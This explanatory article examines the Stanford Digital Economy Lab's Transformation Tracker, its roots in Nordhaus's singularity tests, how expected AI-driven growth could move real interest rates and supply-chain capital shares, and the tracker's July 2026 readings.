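To estimate when the singularity would arrive, Nordhaus extended the two positive trends in a straight line. Capital's share of income would reach 80% around 2100, give or take 20 years, and information capital would take more than a century to reach the same level. These dates are weak evidence about AI because they assume that the trends continue at a pace set before AI could do much office work. A commenter on *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a forum discussion of the paper, also objected that the tests rely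 on a small amount of fairly short-term data and a highly opinionated model of technological change. Nordhaus was more confident that the tests could give early warning of the singularity than that they could predict its date, and he calls the conclusion "tentative" in his published introduction.

### What the tracker kept, dropped and added

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) launched the tracker on 10 June as the Takeoff Tracker, together with the Canaries Dashboard and a monitor of AI adoption. By 1 July the lab had renamed it the Transformation Tracker.

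The lab kept three of Nordhaus's tests: productivity growth, capital's share of income and information capital's share of all capital. If only TFP growth is counted under productivity, five of the twelve indicators belong to these tests, because the lab measures information capital in three ways. The other seven are output growth, labour productivity growth, the real interest rate, two measures of capital's share along supply chains, energy consumption and electricity generation.

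The Stanford Digital Economy Lab dropped two tests because they are hard to measure. One depends on how easily capital replaces labour, and estimates of that are neither timely nor consistent. The other depends on productivity growth that official accounts miss. The lab plans to add an indicator of this growth later, using its GDP-B research.

The lab dropped the ratio of capital to output because the ratio could move in either direction. Nordhaus expects capital to rise ever faster relative to output. The lab agrees that some kinds of capital may accumulate before automation raises output much, as happens in the growth model of Korinek and colleagues. But it expects the ratio to fall eventually, because each machine will produce more and more.

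Part of this disagreement may come from different ways of measuring capital. Nordhaus adjusts for quality, so if this year's $10,000 server does twice as much work as last year's, it counts as twice as much capital. Measured by cost, the amount of capital hasn't changed, and the ratio falls if the better server raises output. The ratio could therefore rise on one measure and fall on the other.

The lab added energy as an indicator because it expects a rapidly growing stock of machines to need a lot of it, even if the machines become much more efficient. Nordhaus is less sure that growth must use more resources. He calculates that the energy needed for a computation has fallen by a factor of about ten trillion since the ENIAC computer of the 1940s. Rising energy use would therefore be stronger evidence for a transformation than flat energy use would be against it.

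### Why expected growth should raise interest rates

Of the twelve indicators, the real interest rate (the rate after subtracting inflation) depends most directly on what people expect. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* that investors who expected transformative AI would push the real interest rate up.

Suppose someone earns $50,000 a year and expects that income to grow 30% annually. In five years they will earn about $186,000, and an extra $1,000 will matter much less to them than it does now, so they have more reason to borrow than to save. If most people are in this position, the interest rate rises until enough of them are willing to lend.

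The simplest version of the argument is a formula called the Ramsey rule:

real interest rate = rate of impatience + expected growth of consumption / σ

The rate of impatience is how much less people value spending a year from now, even if their income stays the same. The number σ measures how willing they are to shift spending between years when the interest rate changes, and economists usually set it between 0.2 and 2. With an impatience of 1% and σ equal to 1, expected growth of 1% gives a real interest rate of 2%, and expected growth of 30% gives 31%. If σ is 2, expected growth of 30% gives a rate of 16%, which is still far above normal.

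People who expect AI to kill everyone have no reason to save either, so this expectation also raises interest rates. A very high rate could therefore mean that investors expect enormous growth, extinction or some chance of each.

In the forum post that preceded their paper, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish pointed out that real interest rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly underestimating how soon it would come.

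Low rates are better evidence that investors don't *expect* transformative AI than that they consider it impossible. The next table shows the ten-year real rate for investors who see some chance of 2% growth for five years followed by 30% for five years, and otherwise expect 2% for all ten years. The calculation uses an impatience of 1% and σ equal to 1, with all rates compounded continuously.

| Chance of 30% growth in years six to ten | Ten-year real interest rate |
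|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 5% | 3.4% |
| 20% | 4.6% |
| 50% | 7.7% |
| 100% | 17.0% |

A 5% chance raises the rate by only 0.4 percentage points, because people save mainly for the futures in which they will be poorer. Ordinary economic news could easily hide a change that small.

The link between growth and interest rates also looks weaker in the data than in this calculation. Chow and colleagues compared real interest rates with professional forecasts of growth over the next ten years in up to 89 countries. On average, a one-point rise in expected growth came with a rise of about half a percentage point in the real rate. An increase in expected growth from 2% to 4% would therefore add only about one point to the rate. Expected growth explained at most about a quarter of the variation in rates, and often only 1%.

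Those comparisons can't establish that growth expectations cause the change in rates. The abstract of a December 2024 version of the paper reports that growth expectations do cause it, based on data from many countries.

Expected growth might also not raise interest rates at all. If people care only about how their spending compares with their neighbours', growth that makes everyone richer doesn't reduce their wish to save. New goods could have the same effect by giving people something worth saving for. People may also save more if they think AI could make them much poorer, for example by taking their job, even if it makes the average person richer.

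Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, built a model in which people's circumstances differ in this way. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11%, but the risk-free interest rate falls to near zero and the extra return that investors demand for holding shares rises from 6% to over 20%. In an earlier model, Maresca (2025) found that competition for wealth before AI arrives could push interest rates up well before any breakthrough. The two results make it hard to treat either a high or a low rate as clear evidence for or against transformative AI.

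The Stanford lab gives another reason to expect high interest rates. If machines become more productive, businesses can afford to pay more interest on loans to buy them. By contrast, Nordhaus wrote that the return on capital and the real interest rate fall to zero as growth accelerates.

The tracker uses the yield on ten-year US government bonds whose payments rise with inflation. This yield can change for reasons unrelated to AI. Heavy government borrowing can raise it because the government competes with other borrowers for savings. The bonds protect lenders from inflation, but their yields can still rise when a central bank raises interest rates to fight it. High real rates would then slow growth in the short run rather than be a sign that it will speed up.

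### Capital's share along the supply chain

The tracker's most unusual indicator is the network-adjusted private capital share. It measures how much of a dollar spent on a product goes to capital rather than labour, counting every supplier. An ordinary capital share covers only the value added by one industry, so a factory with no workers could have a capital share of 100% even if it bought parts that people had assembled by hand.

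Suppose a server sells for $100. The company that assembles it buys $80 of chips, and the chip company buys $30 of materials.

| Company | Value it adds | Paid to labour | Paid to capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server maker | $20 | $8 | $12 |
| Chip company | $50 | $10 | $40 |
| Materials supplier | $30 | $15 | $15 |
| Total | $100 | $33 | $67 |

The server maker's own capital share is 12/20, or 60%, but the network-adjusted share is 67%. One can also calculate it a step at a time:

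network-adjusted share = own capital income per dollar of sales + sum over inputs of (cost of the input per dollar of sales × its network-adjusted share)

The materials supplier's share is 50%. The chip company's is 40/80 + (30/80 × 50%), or about 69%, and the server maker's is 12/100 + (80/100 × 69%), or 67%.

If the share reached 100%, no one would be paid to work at any stage of production. The lab calls this a full "self-replication loop" because machines could then make more machines without paid workers. Such a loop could start in one industry while people still did most of the work elsewhere, so the average for the economy might barely change. The tracker therefore follows the highest share in any industry and the share in electronics manufacturing, which produces the hardware that AI runs on.

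Businesses buy some inputs as long-lasting equipment, and the National Academies report that traditional national accounts tables don't trace where such capital goods come from and go to. In the example, some of the chip company's $40 of capital income pays for chip-making machines, which people may have built. Counting the $40 entirely as capital income would miss their work, so a reading of 100% wouldn't quite prove that the loop was closed. The lab hasn't yet published the working paper that describes its method, which may address this problem.

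As with the ordinary labour share, prices that rise faster than pay could also move this share without any automation.

### How the tracker grades an indicator

The test compares each indicator's recent values with the range one would expect if nothing had changed since 2010. It has five steps:

1. Convert shares to logits, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)). A share can't go above 100%, but its logit can take any value, which makes it easier to fit a trend.
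2. Fit a straight trend to the data up to 2019, usually starting in 1997. The fit allows for the fact that a value above the trend tends to be followed by another one above it.
3. Simulate many alternative histories from this trend and fit a new trend to each one. This accounts for uncertainty about the true trend.
4. Simulate values after 2019 for each history, centred on where its trend stood in 2010 and with no further trend.
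5. Compare the average of the past year's actual data with the simulated averages.

A reading below the 20th percentile of the simulations counts as contradictory evidence. A reading between the 20th and 80th percentiles is neutral, one between the 80th and 95th is mild evidence, and one at or above the 95th is strong evidence.

The choice of 2010 in the fourth step matters most. Suppose a share was 40% in 2010 and has risen by 0.3 percentage points a year, to 44.8% in 2026. If the simulations are centred on 40% and only one in twenty exceeds 43%, that reading is strong evidence. It would be neutral if the simulations continued the old trend, because they would then be centred on 44.8%.

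The lab made this choice so that the continuation of a trend would count as evidence. If capital's share of income rose steadily to 95%, the economy would have been transformed, yet every reading would be neutral under a test that looked only for a break in the trend. But the choice also means that a strong reading can come from an old trend continuing at its old pace.

### The readings for July 2026

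| Indicator | Reading on 1 July 2026 | What the lab observed |
|---|---|---|
| Capital share of income | Strong | Continues its upward trend |
| Software and R&D as a share of business fixed assets | Strong | Continues its upward trend |
| Real interest rate | Mild | Elevated, but within its historical range |
| Information processing equipment as a share of business equipment | Mild | Back to levels of the early 2000s |
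| Software as a share of software and R&D | Mild | Has recovered since the pandemic and is rising |
| Electricity generation growth | Mild | Slightly above average |
| Output growth | Neutral | Around its average |
| TFP growth | Neutral | No break from recent levels |
| Labour productivity growth | Neutral | No break from recent levels |
| Supply-chain capital share, electronics | Neutral | Flat or slightly falling |
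| Supply-chain capital share, highest industry | Neutral | Flat and below its earlier peak |
| Energy consumption growth | Neutral | Around its average |

The lab sees "no decisive evidence of transformation at present". It doesn't combine the readings into a total score.

Six of the twelve indicators show mild or strong evidence, and none shows contradictory evidence. If the indicators were independent and had no trends before 2020, at least six would land in the top fifth by chance only about 2% of the time, but several did have trends, and many move together. Output growth and labour productivity growth share much of the same data, and a boom in software investment could raise both software indicators.

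The cut-offs can also make a small change look important. In the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's launch version, from June, the real interest rate was neutral and there were only three mild readings. By 1 July the real interest rate had become mild evidence, although the lab's description of it had not changed.

Both strong readings continue trends that predate current AI. They also correspond to the two tests that were already positive in Nordhaus's 2017 paper, where he identified software and other intellectual property as the fastest-growing part of information capital. If the simulations had extended the old trends, both readings would probably be neutral.

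Nordhaus warned that economists didn't understand why capital's share was rising, and that some of the increase might come from housing or poor measurement. The record low in the US labour share in 2026 is mostly the same evidence, since labour's share of income falls as capital's rises.

The mild reading for information processing equipment is more informative about the AI boom, because Nordhaus had found that the share of such equipment was falling. Data centres are an obvious explanation for the recovery. But the share was about as high in the early 2000s, after the dot-com boom, and no economic transformation followed.

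### Which indicators should move before growth

If investors foresee a transformation, the real interest rate should be the first indicator to move, possibly years before AI does much of the work people do now. The tracker uses a ten-year rate, which would respond only weakly to growth expected near the end of those ten years. Rates on longer loans would be more useful for a transformation expected in the late 2030s. Comparing them with ten-year rates could also help show whether high rates reflect expected distant growth or current efforts to control inflation.

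Information equipment and electricity generation should come next, because companies must build and power data centres before AI can run in them. All three early indicators now show mild evidence of transformation. The equipment and electricity readings suggest companies are preparing to use much more AI, but don't show that AI will be productive enough to replace many workers. Electricity use can also rise because people buy electric cars or a summer is hot.

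If machines first become able to reproduce themselves in the electronics industry, the supply-chain share for electronics should rise before growth becomes explosive. The share is flat, which is some of the tracker's best evidence that such self-reproduction isn't close. It is much weaker evidence about ordinary office work, which AI could take over while people still built the chips.

So-so automation may also raise capital's share of income before productivity rises. But Nordhaus's 80% mark could come too late to serve as a warning, because in the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, the American economy is already growing 15% a year when capital's share is 55%.
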